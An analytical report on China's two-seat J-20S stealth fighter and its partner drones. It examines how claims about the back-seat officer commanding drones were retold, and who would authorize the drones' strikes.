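# China's two-seat J-20S fighter as a command aircraft for drones, and who authorizes the drones' strikes

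## The aircraft, its partner drones and the steps of a strike

The J-20S is the two-seat version of the J-20, a stealth fighter flown by the air force of China's People's Liberation Army (PLA). The state-owned Aviation Industry Corporation of China (AVIC) designs and builds the J-20 family in Chengdu, in south-west China. Chinese state media say the second crew member can direct drones that fly with the fighter. Using crewed aircraft and drones together on one mission is called crewed-uncrewed teaming (有人机/无人机协同).

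The United States also plans to have pilots control drones from fighters. A Global Times column, 环时枢密院十号's *中国先进无人机扎堆亮相珠海，美国空军：我们面临一个大问题* (2026), points out that the jets they are to use, the F-22, F-35 and F-47, all have one seat. In a J-20S, the pilot in front could leave the drones to the person behind. Published accounts call that person a pilot, an operator or a weapons officer; this report uses "back-seat officer".

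### From computer image to parade

The original single-seat J-20 first flew on 11 January 2011. It appeared in public at the Zhuhai airshow in November 2016 and joined the air force later that year, according to *AVIC building twin-seat version of top fighter jet* (Zhao, 2021). Early aircraft used engines derived from a Russian design, and later ones use Chinese engines (Newdick, 2026, *China's Upgraded J-20A Stealth Fighter Makes Its Zhuhai Debut*). The J-20A is an improved single-seater, while the J-20S has two seats, but some older articles use "J-20A" for the original model.

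Rumours of a two-seater go back to early 2018. AVIC gave the first official hint in January 2021, when a video for the tenth anniversary of the J-20's first flight showed a computer-generated image of four two-seaters in formation. The company did not explain the image, but Zhao treated it as confirmation, arguing that China's state arms makers only show products they have delivered or will soon test.

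Photographs of a two-seat J-20 prototype taxiing at the Chengdu factory airfield emerged on 28 October 2021, and on 5 November a picture on the social network Weibo showed it taking off, still in yellow primer. Dominguez and Rupprecht, in *Image emerges of CAIG's two-seat J-20 prototype in flight*, thought this was probably the maiden flight but could not tell when the picture was taken. The nose lacked its usual grey cover, which suggested to them that the prototype had no radar yet. They also could not say what the air force would call the aircraft. The letter S normally marks a Chinese trainer, and by custom a new combat version would have become the J-20B.

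In November 2024 AVIC confirmed the J-20S name when it showed a half-scale model at Zhuhai, and described a combat aircraft with a role in "tactical" command and control, according to Kadidal's *Two-seat J-20 emerges as potential combat C2 aircraft*. By then several more prototypes had flown. New photographs in mid-2025 showed J-20S aircraft with front-line unit serial numbers that pointed to the 172nd Air Brigade, according to TWZ's *China's Two-Seat J-20 Stealth Fighter Poised To Enter Operational Service*. On 3 September 2025 the J-20S flew over Beijing in the parade for the 80th anniversary of the end of the Second World War.

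At least one brigade most likely has the J-20S, but the number in service is unclear. Two weeks before the parade, China's State Council Information Office said that all the equipment on show came from "currently active main battle systems". Read literally, that includes the J-20S, but the statement is weak evidence because the parade also included drones that Kadidal (2025), in *China accelerates air combat modernisation*, judges to be prototypes still in operational testing. The serial numbers are better evidence, though indirect. In a Taiwanese news report, *中國全球首款雙座隱身戰機殲-20S擬指揮無人僚機改寫空戰*, 吳 (2026) writes that the type is "reportedly" reaching units and estimates that deliveries of all J-20 versions totaled more than 300 by the end of 2025. Li (2026), in *China's J-20A stealth fighter to make first airshow performance*, lists the aircraft the air force named for the flying displays at Zhuhai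 in December 2026, which include the J-20A but not the J-20S.

### Three partner drones

A partner drone is an uncrewed combat aircraft that works with a crewed fighter. Chinese writers usually call it a "loyal wingman" (忠诚僚机). Three types often come up in connection with the J-20 family.

The GJ-11 is a stealthy, tailless flying-wing attack drone that carries bombs and other air-to-surface weapons internally. China first showed it in 2019, and an air force film in November 2025 revealed that it had entered service. According to Global Times' *State media new footage offers rare, multi-angle look at GJ-11 drone* (2026), crews fly it from a ground control cabin that a transport aircraft can carry to the front, and they have hit a target in a first live strike.

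Feihong, which belongs to the state space and missile company CASC rather than to AVIC, makes the FH-97A. CASC's Li Bo told state radio that the drone's internal bay can hold air-to-air missiles or bombs (吴, 符 and 杨, 2026, *第十六届中国航展明日开幕 多款国产先进无人机集中亮相*). Feihong had shown only models until December 2026, when a real aircraft appeared at Zhuhai along with photographs of one taking off. Newdick (2026), in *China's FH-97A Loyal Wingman Drone Reappears As A Real Aircraft*, noticed air force insignia on the fuselage, which may mean that the air force is evaluating the drone.

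The GJ-12 belongs to the air force, which withheld even its name for more than a year. At the 2025 parade it was labelled only "uncrewed wingman". According to *无人装备成为中国航展“明星展品”* (2026), a front-page report in China Youth Daily (中国青年报), the air force displayed it at Zhuhai in December 2026 as a stealthy wingman drone with guided weapons for air and ground targets. The report gives its main tasks as suppressing air defences, helping fighters to control the air and supporting troops. It is unclear how many the air force has or how far their crews have got in training.

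These drones are less closely tied to the two-seater than the phrase "loyal wingman" suggests. *第十六届中国航展珠海开幕在即* (2026), by the Hong Kong broadcaster Phoenix TV (凤凰卫视), calls the FH-97A the J-20's loyal wingman without specifying a version of the J-20, and adds that the drone can also fight alone. The report by 吳 names the GJ-11 as a drone that the J-20S is "believed" to direct, while China's state broadcaster, CCTV, has described it as a future wingman for "main combat aircraft" in general. Other candidates include four new types that Chinese announcers at the 2025 parade presented as drones of this kind, two of them large tailless aircraft billed as "unmanned air dominance planes".

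### What "commanding a drone" can mean

Suppose a fighter crew sends a drone ahead to bomb an air-defence radar. People or machines must complete several steps before the bomb falls, and one further step must remain possible throughout.

1. Find. A sensor on the drone, the fighter or some other aircraft picks up a signal and works out where it comes from.
2. Identify. A person or a program concludes that the signal belongs to an enemy missile battery and not, say, to a civilian airport.
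3. Assign the target. Someone, or some program, tells a particular drone to deal with that radar.
4. Authorize the attack. A human decides that this particular target may be attacked. Strike authorization can turn on things that no sensor detects, such as an order that puts a whole district off limits.
5. Release the weapon. A command from outside, or an action by the drone's own computer, drops the bomb or fires the missile.
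6. Call it off. Someone withdraws permission because the battery has moved, or because a bus has stopped beside it. This takes a working radio link, and once the weapon has left the aircraft it is usually too late.

An air force can divide these steps among people in many ways. The officer in the rear cockpit might assign the target, authorize the attack and release the weapon with one press of a button. Alternatively, a commander on the ground might approve a list of targets before take-off, so that the back-seat officer only has to pick which drone goes to which target. A journalist could fairly write in both cases that the back-seat officer commands the drones, but that officer decides what they attack only in the first case.

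Most of the published wording fits either arrangement. In 2021 Fu Qianshao, an aircraft expert who had served in the air force for decades, told Zhao that the person in the back seat would be "coordinating strike operations" by the fighter and attack drones. In November 2026 the military commentator Wang Mingliang went a little further and said that the back-seat officer can help to "assign targets", according to the English account in *China's state media gives key details on China's upgraded J-20A, J-20S* (Li, 2026). Assigning targets is the third step, and his statement doesn't make clear who performs the fourth.

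A Chinese article from the same week, 北青网's *歼-20A与歼-20S有何区别 从单座制空到双座智能协同* (2026), is vaguer still. It says the back-seat officer provides other aircraft with 目标指示 and 任务分配, roughly "target indication" and "task allocation". Target indication can mean no more than passing on where a target is. At Zhuhai, a CASC representative used the same term for one of the jobs of the CH-7, a reconnaissance drone that finds targets for long-range weapons fired by others and does not authorize strikes. But the article also calls the back-seat officer a new kind of "commander" of the whole airborne combat system, and commanders normally do give orders to attack. These terms alone don't establish whether the officer authorizes the drones' strikes.

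### Approving an attack and being able to stop one

A human can be involved in the fourth step in two ways. In the first, a human must approve each attack before the drone may release a weapon. Engineers and lawyers often call this having a human "in the loop". In the second, the drone selects and attacks targets within limits that people have set beforehand, while a human watches and can stop it. The usual term for this is having a human "on the loop".

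The difference matters in practice when the back-seat officer doesn't respond, who may be busy, wounded or cut off from the drone by jamming. A drone that needs approval for each attack will then hold its fire, while one that the officer only supervises will go ahead unless its designers programmed it to break off when it loses contact. Supervision therefore depends on the radio link and the officer's attention, both of which are likely to be at their worst during an air battle.

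The FH-97A shows how hard it can be to tell advance approval of each attack from supervision when the only source is a short description. According to Newdick, Feihong claims that the drone can detect and engage a target by itself after an operator gives permission. This may mean that the operator approves each attack in advance, but if the drone detects its target after receiving permission, the operator has approved an attack without knowing what the drone would find. That permission might cover one radar at a known position, or anything that emits a radar signal within fifty kilometres. The second is much closer to supervision, and would not be strike authorization in the sense of a decision about a particular target.

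### Whose word carries weight

Very little public information about the J-20S comes from its crews or their commanders, so the source of each claim matters.

The air force decides who may order an attack, so its regulations would be better evidence than anything an engineer or a journalist might say. But its public statements give little detail. *从“双20”列阵看人民空军77年奋飞征程* (张 and 李, 2026), an article from the armed forces' own newspaper, lists "guiding strikes" (引导打击) among the J-20's tasks in exercises, which could mean anything from passing on coordinates to giving the order.

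AVIC and its named designers come next, as does Feihong for the FH-97A. They know what the cockpit displays and what commands the drone accepts, but they also have a product to promote. A designer's statement that the back-seat officer can send a drone an attack command does not show that the air force lets the officer do so on his or her own judgement.

CCTV ranks third. It has access to bases and crews that nobody else has, and its footage can establish things that its narration does not. But it tends to mix its own reporting with its guests' opinions. Li's November 2026 account draws on a CCTV report, Wang's comments in that report and a separate interview with another commentator, Song Zhongping. The account does not attribute its central sentence, about the back-seat officer managing drone formations, to anyone.

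Commentators such as Wang, Song and Fu come fourth. Many are retired officers, and they may well be right, but they don't speak for the air force or AVIC. Later accounts tend to present their remarks as more official than they are. 吳, for instance, first attributes a description of the J-20S to the Chinese military, then cites two state newspapers quoting experts as the basis for the account.

Foreign analysts are the least reliable sources on Chinese intentions, because they work mostly from public statements and photographs. TWZ's suggestion that the second crew member would control drones "to varying degrees" is an informed inference. Foreign analysts rank near the top on the airframe itself, since almost everything in the public record about the prototypes between 2021 and 2024 comes from people outside the Chinese government who studied pictures taken near the Chengdu runway.

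The remaining question about the J-20S is which human decides that a drone flying with it may attack a particular target. It could be the back-seat officer, the pilot in front, a drone crew in a control cabin far behind them, or a commander who approved the target before takeoff. If the permission was broad enough, perhaps nobody decided on that particular target.

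## What the designers said and how it has been retold

AVIC's engineers and its spokesman have said little in public about the J-20S and drones, and most of what they have said is general. The more specific claims, such as the claim that the second crew member guides drones onto their targets, come from commentators and from journalists who reported the commentators' remarks as official.

### What AVIC's people said

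At the Zhuhai airshow in September 2021, a month before photographs of the prototype emerged, a reporter asked Yang Wei, the J-20's chief designer, about a two-seat version. According to the Shanghai magazine Xinmin Weekly, Yang replied jokingly, asking whether such an aircraft existed and saying that if it did, it would certainly not be a trainer but would have been developed "to improve the equipment" (为了装备提升). Chen, in *Video Of Mysterious Chinese Twin-seat Stealth Fighter Emerges*, translates the last phrase as "to increase combat effectiveness", which is slightly stronger than the Chinese. Yang does not mention drones in either version.

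Xinmin Weekly then speculated about what the improvement might be. It considered a bombing role unlikely, because the air force already had the J-16 for that and bombs hung under the wings would spoil the J-20's stealth. It then cited the American website TWZ, which had guessed that the person in the back would control drones, and noted that Chinese commentators were saying much the same online. A few paragraphs later, the magazine stated as fact that the back-seat operator can command large numbers of drones, so at least one early Chinese account of the role rests partly on an American guess.

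Chen also noticed that pictures at the 2021 show presented a two-seat J-20 as a "mother ship" for drones, but doesn't name the exhibitor. The pictures are evidence that the idea was already circulating in Zhuhai, but they don't establish that the J-20's designers shared it.

Yang did bring up drones a year later, at an AVIC press conference on 7 November 2022. He was explaining that aircraft fight as parts of a system: four J-20s make a small system, and a J-20 with a J-16 and a J-10C makes another. According to *China's J-20 fighter jet to keep receiving upgrades* (Liu and Fan, 2022), he then added that "recent news reports also suggested" that the J-20 could fly with drones, which would be a system too. A chief designer citing the news on what his own aircraft can do is odd. Perhaps he wasn't free to confirm it and the press gave him a way to mention it anyway. But because he was citing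 those reports, his remark can't confirm them, and he didn't specify which version of the J-20 he meant or who would command the drones.

AVIC itself first described the J-20S on 10 November 2024. Its spokesman, Wu Jiwei, said the aircraft was good at winning control of the air, precision strikes on land and sea targets, battlefield awareness, electronic jamming, and "tactical command and control". He added that it could "team up with unmanned planes in air combat" (Zhao, 2024, *Twin-seat J-20S stealth fighter to be unveiled*).

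The Chinese wording that 樊 (2024) gives in a report for Global Times mentions command and drones separately. "Tactical command and control" (战术指挥控制) ends a list, after battlefield awareness and jamming. The drones appear only in the next clause, with a different word, 协同, which means working together and does not imply that anyone is in charge. A translation posted on X, which The Aviationist (2024) embedded in its story, has the same two parts in the same order, so AVIC probably issued or displayed a single text.

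AVIC may well have meant that the J-20S commands drones, but that conclusion depends on joining the two parts of its statement. The command function could also concern other crewed fighters, and neither part mentions the second seat.

The day after the September 2025 parade, Zhao (2025) reported in *Sky's no limit* that "designers at AVIC" said the J-20S could coordinate with unmanned aircraft in combat. Their description is almost word for word what Zhao had reported from Wu ten months earlier, so the two reports should be counted as one statement. Both passages credit the aircraft with a "supreme ability" to win control of the air, list the same functions in the same order and introduce the drones with "in addition to conventional tasks". The main difference is that "team up with" has become "coordinate with". Perhaps the designers wrote the text that Wu read out, in which case both attributions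 are correct.

Later that month, Gong Feng, deputy chief designer at AVIC's institute in Chengdu, spoke about the J-20 under his own name. In *J-20 fighter can easily penetrate air-defense networks, designer says*, Zhao and Liu (2025) call this the first detailed introduction to the aircraft by a project insider. Gong talked mostly about stealth, range, sensors and missiles. He also said that the J-20 can team up with drones and early-warning aircraft to form a combat system.

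Gong was speaking about the J-20 in general, at an air show where the air force was displaying the original single-seater. This somewhat weakens the idea that the second seat exists for the drones. If a single-seat J-20 can also work with them, a second person may make the job easier without being necessary.

The drones' developers have come closer to identifying a human decision-maker. At the 2022 airshow, one of them told Global Times that a partner drone would collect and filter information to help pilots make decisions, and that pilots would become more like commanders of a formation. Global Times' *China debuts scale model of J-20S* (2024) repeats the remark in connection with the FH-97A. The developer didn't specify whether pilots would decide which targets to attack or only where to send each drone. Nor could the developer have said which of the J-20S's two crew members would decide,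 since AVIC had not yet acknowledged that the aircraft existed.

In each of these statements, the designers describe a function without saying who approves an attack. That is for the air force to decide, so the omission isn't suspicious in itself. But anyone who attributes a rule about strike authorization to "the designers" goes beyond what these designers said.

### Where the "command aircraft" came from

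The phrase "command aircraft" comes from Zhang Xuefeng, a retired PLA officer who comments on military equipment. He told Global Times in November 2024 that the J-20S had "potential" in that role. In the Chinese report by 樊, he judged from the direction of aviation technology in China and abroad that the J-20S may (或将) be able to command loyal wingmen. Zhang also said he thought it could command drones in combat, but that every country was still exploring how crewed and uncrewed aircraft should coordinate. He didn't claim to know how this particular aircraft worked.

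State media soon dropped the caution. Huanqiu's *全球唯一双座隐身战机*, on Global Times' Chinese website, repeats AVIC's description of the aircraft's functions almost unchanged and calls it a "command node" because of them. The heading above the passage goes further and calls it a battlefield "commander" (指挥官). 北青网's *双座隐身战机歼-20S有多强* (2026) similarly ends its description by calling the J-20 the commander of a new system of air combat. An aircraft can't hold authority, however, and neither article identifies the person who would give the orders.

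Even careful publications abroad lost some of the distinctions. Kadidal, writing for the defence publisher Janes, reports AVIC as saying that the J-20S "could have a role" as a command-and-control aircraft, whereas AVIC had listed command and control as one ability among several. This change is small, and a second one matters more. Kadidal cites an expert in Global Times as saying that a second crew member could manage "complex operations such as radar detection and missile attack", and applies this to the J-20S.

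The expert, Zhang, was talking about older fighters. He said their pilots needed help with the radar and missiles because the aircraft had so little automation, and that modern fighters have largely removed that reason for a second seat. He argued for a second seat in the J-20S because the extra person could process data and command other aircraft. Someone who knows only Kadidal's version would think a Chinese source had said that the back-seat officer helps fire missiles.

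By November 2026, some headlines presented the role as settled fact. El Español's *China dedica el segundo asiento de su caza biplaza J-20S* (2026) reports that China is dedicating the second seat to a drone operator. In the Chinese descriptions from that month, the officer also has several other jobs, including planning missions against targets on land and at sea.

### How commentators came to speak for the government

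The claim that the J-20S can direct drones' strikes, as well as team with drones, first appears in Zhao's 2024 article, a few paragraphs below Wu's statement. The commentator Song Zhongping first cited "an introduction from the AVIC" about the aircraft's awareness of the battlefield, and inferred that it could serve as a small early-warning platform. He then said that it "can also guide drones to carry out strikes against targets". Wu had described the J-20S teaming up with drones in air combat, but the only strikes he mentioned were the fighter's own. Because Song began by citing AVIC, a hurried reader could mistake the whole passage for company information.

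Other outlets then treated the China Daily article as a defence ministry publication. Defense Mirror's *China Confirms Twin-cockpit J-20S Stealth Fighter; Model on Display at Zhuhai Airshow* (2024) quotes Wu from Chinamil.com and calls that site the official publication of China's defence ministry. The site had most likely reposted the China Daily story. The Aviationist wrote that the ministry had announced the aircraft, called the text a press release, and put quotation marks around Zhao's paraphrase of Wu. Fu Qianshao had made a remark about guided weapons to China Daily, but Airforce Technology attributed it to an "expert cited by the MND" (Ministry of National Defense).

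The American website 19FortyFive, the last in this chain of retellings, quotes Song's sentence about guiding drones to their targets from "the MND report" and relies on Airforce Technology to explain who Song is. The retellings kept his words intact but gave them the authority of the ministry, although the claim is only Song's. If the ministry itself had said that the J-20S guides drones in strikes, that would be some of the best public evidence there is.

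A similar retelling followed the 2025 parade. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Chinese Parade Emphasizes Operational Fifth-Gen Fighters, Unmanned Aircraft* reports that China Daily "acknowledged" that the second crew member performs electronic warfare and guides unmanned aircraft to hit enemy targets. In Zhao's article, this is Fu's opinion, and Fu thought only that the jet was "likely" to do one or the other. The magazine left out "likely", reported both roles instead of one or the other, and used "acknowledged", which makes the opinion sound like a fact admitted by a state newspaper.

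Fu himself was less sure when 樊 and 刘 (2025) interviewed him about the same parade for *歼-20S首次亮相*. He said the aircraft could put China ahead in crewed-uncrewed teaming "if it really has" (如果它确实具备) the ability to command drone wingmen.

The magazine attributed two more individual opinions to official sources. Fu had said that a two-seater can have backup flight controls in the rear cockpit. The magazine wrote that "the government said" this, and 19FortyFive later repeated the line. Wu Peixin, an industry observer, had told Zhao that drones would be able to plot their own way through enemy defences and destroy targets, but he was describing a trend among air powers generally. The magazine wrote that "Chinese state media said" the more advanced drones would strike without human guidance.

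China Daily belongs to the state and chooses whom to quote, so the authorities presumably don't mind seeing Fu's view in print. The same newspapers also print commentators who hedge or disagree, and official tolerance of an opinion does not make it an official statement of how the air force would use the aircraft.

### Additions that would change who decides

Most of the changes so far concern who made a claim. A few retellings add a detail that, if genuine, would bear directly on who authorizes the drones' strikes.

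The number of drones matters because one officer might manage to approve each attack by two or three of them, but with a swarm of dozens could hardly do more than set limits and watch. Army Recognition's *China's new dual-seat J-20S stealth fighter pioneers advanced drone control capability* says the rear seat allows "control over swarms" of drones. Its next sentence attributes to AVIC representatives only the claim that the new abilities should allow "more coordinated missions", but it is easy to read the swarms as AVIC's claim too. The website isn't very careful in any case. It gives the scale of the model at Zhuhai as 1:5, while Janes, which photographed the model, gives 1:2.

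吳, citing Global Times and People's Daily, writes that the back-seat officer supervises several autonomous drones through "mission-level commands" (任務層級指令) instead of steering them continuously. Such a command would give a drone a task, such as suppressing the air defences along a stretch of coast, and leave it to work out the details, perhaps including the choice of individual targets.

The expression doesn't appear in Li's Global Times report from a week earlier, which otherwise closely matches 吳's account. It could come from a People's Daily article, though 吳 doesn't identify one, or from Army Recognition, whose X account supplied the photograph at the top of the story. If it came from Army Recognition, the Chinese phrase is a translation of a Western website's wording, misattributed to China's state press. 吳's article doesn't show where the phrase came from, so it is unsafe to treat it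 as China's description of its own system until someone finds it in a Chinese original.

The third addition, in another 19FortyFive article, goes furthest. The article claims that Chinese state media and commentators have "described the division of labor plainly", with the front-seat pilot flying the aircraft and "making engagement decisions". Engaging a target means attacking it, so this pilot would make at least some of the decisions to attack. The Chinese texts of November 2026 are less definite. Li says the front-seat pilot concentrates on flying and air combat, and 北青网 describes the role in much the same terms.

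The two Chinese texts describe what each person is busy doing, but 19FortyFive's paraphrase turns this into a rule about who decides. The paraphrase is understandable, since a pilot fighting an air battle presumably decides when to fire the aircraft's own missiles. But a reader might conclude from the rule that the back-seat officer can't authorize a drone's attack, which neither Chinese text claims.

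### The Japanese study and its footnotes

The most authoritative-looking retelling comes from the National Institute for Defense Studies (NIDS), the research institute of Japan's defence ministry, with the usual disclaimer that the views are not the institute's own. *The Rapid Evolution of China's Air Power* (Aita, 2025), published two days after the parade, introduced the J-20S as the fighter that remotely controls a new stealth drone and described its "evolution into an airborne command center".

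Aita writes that Chinese officials emphasized at a press conference that the J-20S connects to China's BeiDou navigation satellites and to ground radars, and that the drone acts as a node in a network that supplies a live picture of the battle. Officials did hold a press conference about the parade on 20 August 2025, and Aita quotes from it elsewhere, citing People's Daily. For the details about the J-20S, however, Aita cites an article on China.com, a web portal that also republishes other outlets' stories. The article's headline is a question about whether the J-20S will appear at the parade at all.

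Aita dates that article to 25 August, five days after the press conference. If officials had just explained how the aircraft would share data with its drones, a Chinese website would probably not still have been publishing speculation about whether the aircraft would appear. The details more likely came from the portal or a commentator and were confused with the press conference during the writing. They may still be accurate, since modern fighters generally exchange data with satellites and ground stations, but the footnote doesn't support attributing them to officials.

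A second footnote has a similar problem. It follows the statement that the J-20S was presented at the 2024 Zhuhai airshow as an airborne tactical command centre, but the note is about which missiles the FH-97 drone can carry, and it cites an Interesting Engineering article about that drone. AVIC's own list of functions would have been a better reference, though it supports only "tactical command and control".

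Aita then says the parade made the concept clearer, with artificial intelligence helping the rear-seat pilot process information and control several drones in real time. This passage is the paper's closest description of who would be in charge of the drones, and it has no footnote. The parade can't have shown this, because the J-20S flew overhead while the new drone went by on a truck.

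## How the work is divided between the two seats

Zhang Xuefeng, the commentator who first described the J-20S as a possible command aircraft, also made the fullest public argument for its second seat. Speaking to 樊 at Zhuhai in November 2024, he began by explaining why older fighters had two seats.

### Zhang's case for a second person

Zhang said that in earlier generations of fighters, a two-seat version usually followed the single-seater for two reasons. Pilots new to the aircraft could learn it with an experienced pilot on board, and someone had to help with the radar and missiles. The J-10S, the two-seat version of an older Chinese fighter, trains pilots in peacetime. In war, it would fight for control of the air and attack ground targets.

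Both reasons had weakened by the time stealth fighters arrived, because realistic simulators could replace much of the training and automation could replace much of the help. A second seat had also become a bigger drawback, because it needs a larger canopy, which makes it harder to design an aircraft that is stealthy and can cruise at supersonic speed. According to Zhang, the United States considered a two-seat F-22 but dropped it because of cost and other factors.

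Zhang then argued that partner drones give the second seat a new purpose, because the extra person can command them. Some drones would act as distant sensors and others would carry additional weapons. He compared the crewed fighter to a number ten in football, the playmaker who both scores goals and sets them up for teammates. The fighter could destroy a target itself or direct the attack so that a drone destroys it.

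Zhang's comparison illustrates the teamwork clearly but is a poor guide to who authorizes a strike. When a playmaker passes to a striker, the striker decides whether to shoot, so the comparison, taken literally, would leave the decision to attack with the drone. Zhang presumably didn't mean that, since he also said that the fighter would "command the attack" (指挥进攻).

Zhang used the number ten comparison again after the September 2025 parade, this time for the additional pilot; in 2024 he had used it for the aircraft. "Having one more pilot means having one more mission commander," he said, as quoted in Defense Mirror's *China Debuts “World’s First” Twin Seater Stealth Jet, J-20S* (2025). He added that this pilot could command "the members of the warplane formation", which might include other crewed fighters as well as drones.

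In 2024 he said only that a second person makes it easier (更加有利于) for crewed aircraft and drones to fight together, which leaves open the possibility that a lone pilot could manage it. He also called the two-seater an exploratory attempt.

The second seat has also been explained by roles other than drone command. Before AVIC confirmed the aircraft, a Global Times article suggested that a two-seat J-20 might serve as a tactical bomber, an electronic warfare aircraft or a carrier strike aircraft, according to Tate's *China may be developing first two-seat stealth combat aircraft*. Any of these roles could occupy a second crew member without drones, and AVIC itself lists precision strikes and jamming among the J-20S's strengths.

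### What each person does

The most detailed account of the crew's duties comes from a CCTV report of 1 November 2026, in which Wang Mingliang appeared as a commentator. In Li's English version, the pilot in front concentrates on flying and air combat, while the back-seat officer manages drone formations, coordinates battlefield information and plans missions against targets on land and at sea.

This division may come from CCTV's narration rather than from Wang. Neither Li nor the Japanese edition of the People's Daily website (人民網, *新世代ステルス戦闘機「殲20」「殲20A」「殲20S」の違いは何か*, 2026) attributes it to anyone. Both credit Wang with the next statement, that the officer also operates the aircraft's own detection and communication systems and supports other aircraft with information and targets.

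The Chinese wording differs from the English in important ways. 北青网 doesn't name Wang, but it lists the same duties in the same order as the Japanese version, which credits CCTV, so its wording is probably close to the broadcast.

| Chinese text (北青网) | Close translation | English account (Li) |
|---|---|---|
| 无人编队指挥 | command of uncrewed formations | "manage unmanned aircraft formations" |
| 对地对海任务规划 | planning of missions against land and sea targets | "plan missions against targets on land and at sea" |
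| 目标指示和任务分配 | target indication and task allocation | "assign targets" |
| 协调控制 | coordination and control | "coordinate operations among multiple platforms" |
| 空中作战体系指挥官 | commander of the air combat system | "airborne mission coordinator" |

The English account is milder than the Chinese text in several places. "Manage" loses the sense of 指挥, the ordinary military word for commanding a unit, and "coordinator" is weaker than "commander". Someone reading only the English would underestimate the authority the Chinese text gives the officer.

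"Assign targets" is more definite than the Chinese, in which the officer indicates targets and allocates tasks. Doing both comes close to assigning targets, since the officer passes on the position of a radar and gives an aircraft the job of dealing with it. But in the text, the officer provides these services to "other aircraft" (其他飞机), while the drones come up in the previous sentence, which covers command of uncrewed formations. The other aircraft could include a crewed J-16, whose pilot could look at the target and decline to fire, whereas a drone has nobody on board to do so.

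The officer probably also assigns targets to the drones, since it would be strange to command a drone formation without doing so. But neither sentence mentions approving an attack or releasing a weapon.

The second crew member's job is also a lot of work for one person. Zhang had argued that automation freed this officer from the radar, but Wang puts the officer back in charge of the aircraft's detection systems. With communications, strike planning and support for other aircraft to handle as well, the officer can give the drones only part of their attention. CCTV's account, as these outlets carried it, leaves open which crew member is in charge of the aircraft, which would matter if the two disagreed about a target.

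### The contrast with American fighters

By December 2026, Global Times had published a stronger version of Zhang's argument, which treated a second crew member as necessary rather than just helpful. Its columnist, 环时枢密院十号, wrote that drones will have only limited ability to fight by themselves for quite a long time (相当长时间), so they will mostly have to work with crewed fighters and will need someone in the back seat to act as their operator.

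The column applies the same logic to the J-16, a two-seat fighter without the J-20's stealth. The air force therefore already had an aircraft with a second seat for an officer to direct drones. Because the J-20S is stealthy, it would let the officer do so from closer to enemy defences.

The column adds that American pilots will have to fly, fight and direct drones all at once. As evidence, it cites an admission by Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey of the US Air Force that the volume of data would overwhelm them. It blames American planners for expecting too much of the drones' autonomy.

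The column makes Cropsey's remarks at a conference on 1 December sound like more of an admission about drones than they were. Trevithick (2026), in *Pilots ‘Risk Drowning In Data’ When Controlling Future CCA Drones*, quotes him as describing "a massive cognitive load that is literally overwhelming the ability of our operators". Cropsey was talking about military workloads in general at that point and only afterwards turned to drones, but the column runs the two passages together as one quotation and puts "pilots" (飞行员) at the start. His line about drowning people in data was a warning about what might happen "if we're not careful".

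In the remarks Trevithick reports, Cropsey wants controls as simple as a smartphone's, so that the choice in battle is "largely intuitive". He doesn't blame poor autonomy or ask for a second crew member. While talking about displays, he also mentions "the individual that's responsible for making lethal decisions". Though made in passing, this remark is more direct about authority than anything in the Chinese descriptions of the back seat.

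The column's claim that the Americans are betting on autonomy has some outside support. The Royal Australian Air Force also says the US approach to teaming emphasizes advanced autonomy, whereas the PLA concentrates on software and algorithms for integrating autonomous systems. But Major General Joseph Kunkel, then the US Air Force's director of force design, said in January 2025 that one fighter could control more drones than the service had thought, and with less sophisticated autonomy. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Now CCAs Can Do Things ‘We Didn’t Think Were Possible’* reports that he based this on tests and simulations.

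According to the column, the United States doesn't build a two-seat stealth fighter because American manufacturers can barely deliver their existing orders. Other explanations are more mundane. 吳 mentions that the F-35's airframe has no room for a second seat, and Zhang cited the cost of a two-seat F-22.

American pilots have meanwhile started directing drones without a second crew member. In October 2026, an F-22 pilot in flight gave high-level directives to a YFQ-44A, one of the US Air Force's new partner drones, according to Stassis (2026), in *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight*. In a US Navy simulator demonstration, F-35 pilots controlled several drones with touch-screen tablets, according to NAVAIR's *F-35 pilots and Navy Collaborative Combat Aircraft hone tactics*. Naval Aviation News also covers the demonstration in *F-35 Pilots, Navy Collaborative Combat Aircraft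 Hone Tactics in Joint Simulation Environment* (2026).

So a second seat isn't necessary for sending instructions to a drone. It is much less certain that a lone pilot could keep track of several drones while under fire. The F-22 flight involved only one drone, and a heavy workload is easier to handle in a simulated mission than in a real one. The column exaggerates Cropsey's words, but the concern behind it is reasonable.

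### Whether automation could replace the second person

The history in Zhang's column gives a reason to doubt that the back seat will last. Automation took over the second crew member's work with the radar and missiles, and it could take over the work with drones too. Zhang avoids this conclusion by predicting that drones will stay limited, but the only evidence given is that the new drones at Zhuhai are meant to work with crewed aircraft, which a designer might want even for a drone that fights well alone.

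Engineers are also trying to lighten the load on a single pilot. BAE Systems, a British arms company, has developed a helmet display intended to make pilots "one-person command centers", as Sampson (2026) reports in *As fighter pilots prepare to command drone wingmen, BAE bets on new helmet tech*. *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft* (2026) examines another option, autopilots that would manoeuvre the crewed jet during combat while the pilot attends to other tasks. The pilot would still have to monitor the autopilot, so this doesn't free as much attention as a second pilot might.

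Practice also reduced the workload of American pilots, according to Autonomy Global's *An Inside Look at the Air Force’s Robot Wingmen*. The pilots at first wanted as much information and control as they could get. After many sessions, mostly in simulators, they trusted the drones more and asked for less data. But a pilot who sees less of a drone's data is also less likely to notice when it has picked the wrong target.

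Better drones could even make the officer busier. A drone that needs no steering can search for targets and send each one back for approval, so the officer has more decisions to make even though flying the drone takes less effort. For this reason, Hurault, Jarry and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Reinforcement for Aircrew Coordination With Autonomous Collaborative Platforms in Next-Generation Fighters*, expect aircrews to face more decisions at shorter intervals.

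Whether automation makes the second seat redundant depends largely on what the air force lets drones do without human approval. If a human must approve every attack, more capable drones may take up more of the second officer's time. If drones are allowed to attack within preset limits, one busy pilot might be able to supervise them, making the workload argument for a second person much weaker.

### How many drones one officer could supervise

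环时枢密院十号 writes that American planners first wanted two drones for each fighter and later as many as eight, but gives no Chinese figure. Trevithick cites past proposals of three to eight and says the current American number is unclear. On the Chinese side, 吳 says only that the officer supervises "several" drones (多架).

The experiment by Hurault and colleagues at the French air force academy's research centre gives a rough sense of the difficulty. Forty military aircrew, about 24 years old on average, flew a low-level route in a virtual-reality simulator for fifteen minutes. Every ninety seconds, the cockpit display showed a target and a reference point, with a statement, supposedly from a drone, about where one lay in relation to the other. Half of the statements were false, and the participants had ten seconds to judge whether each one was correct.

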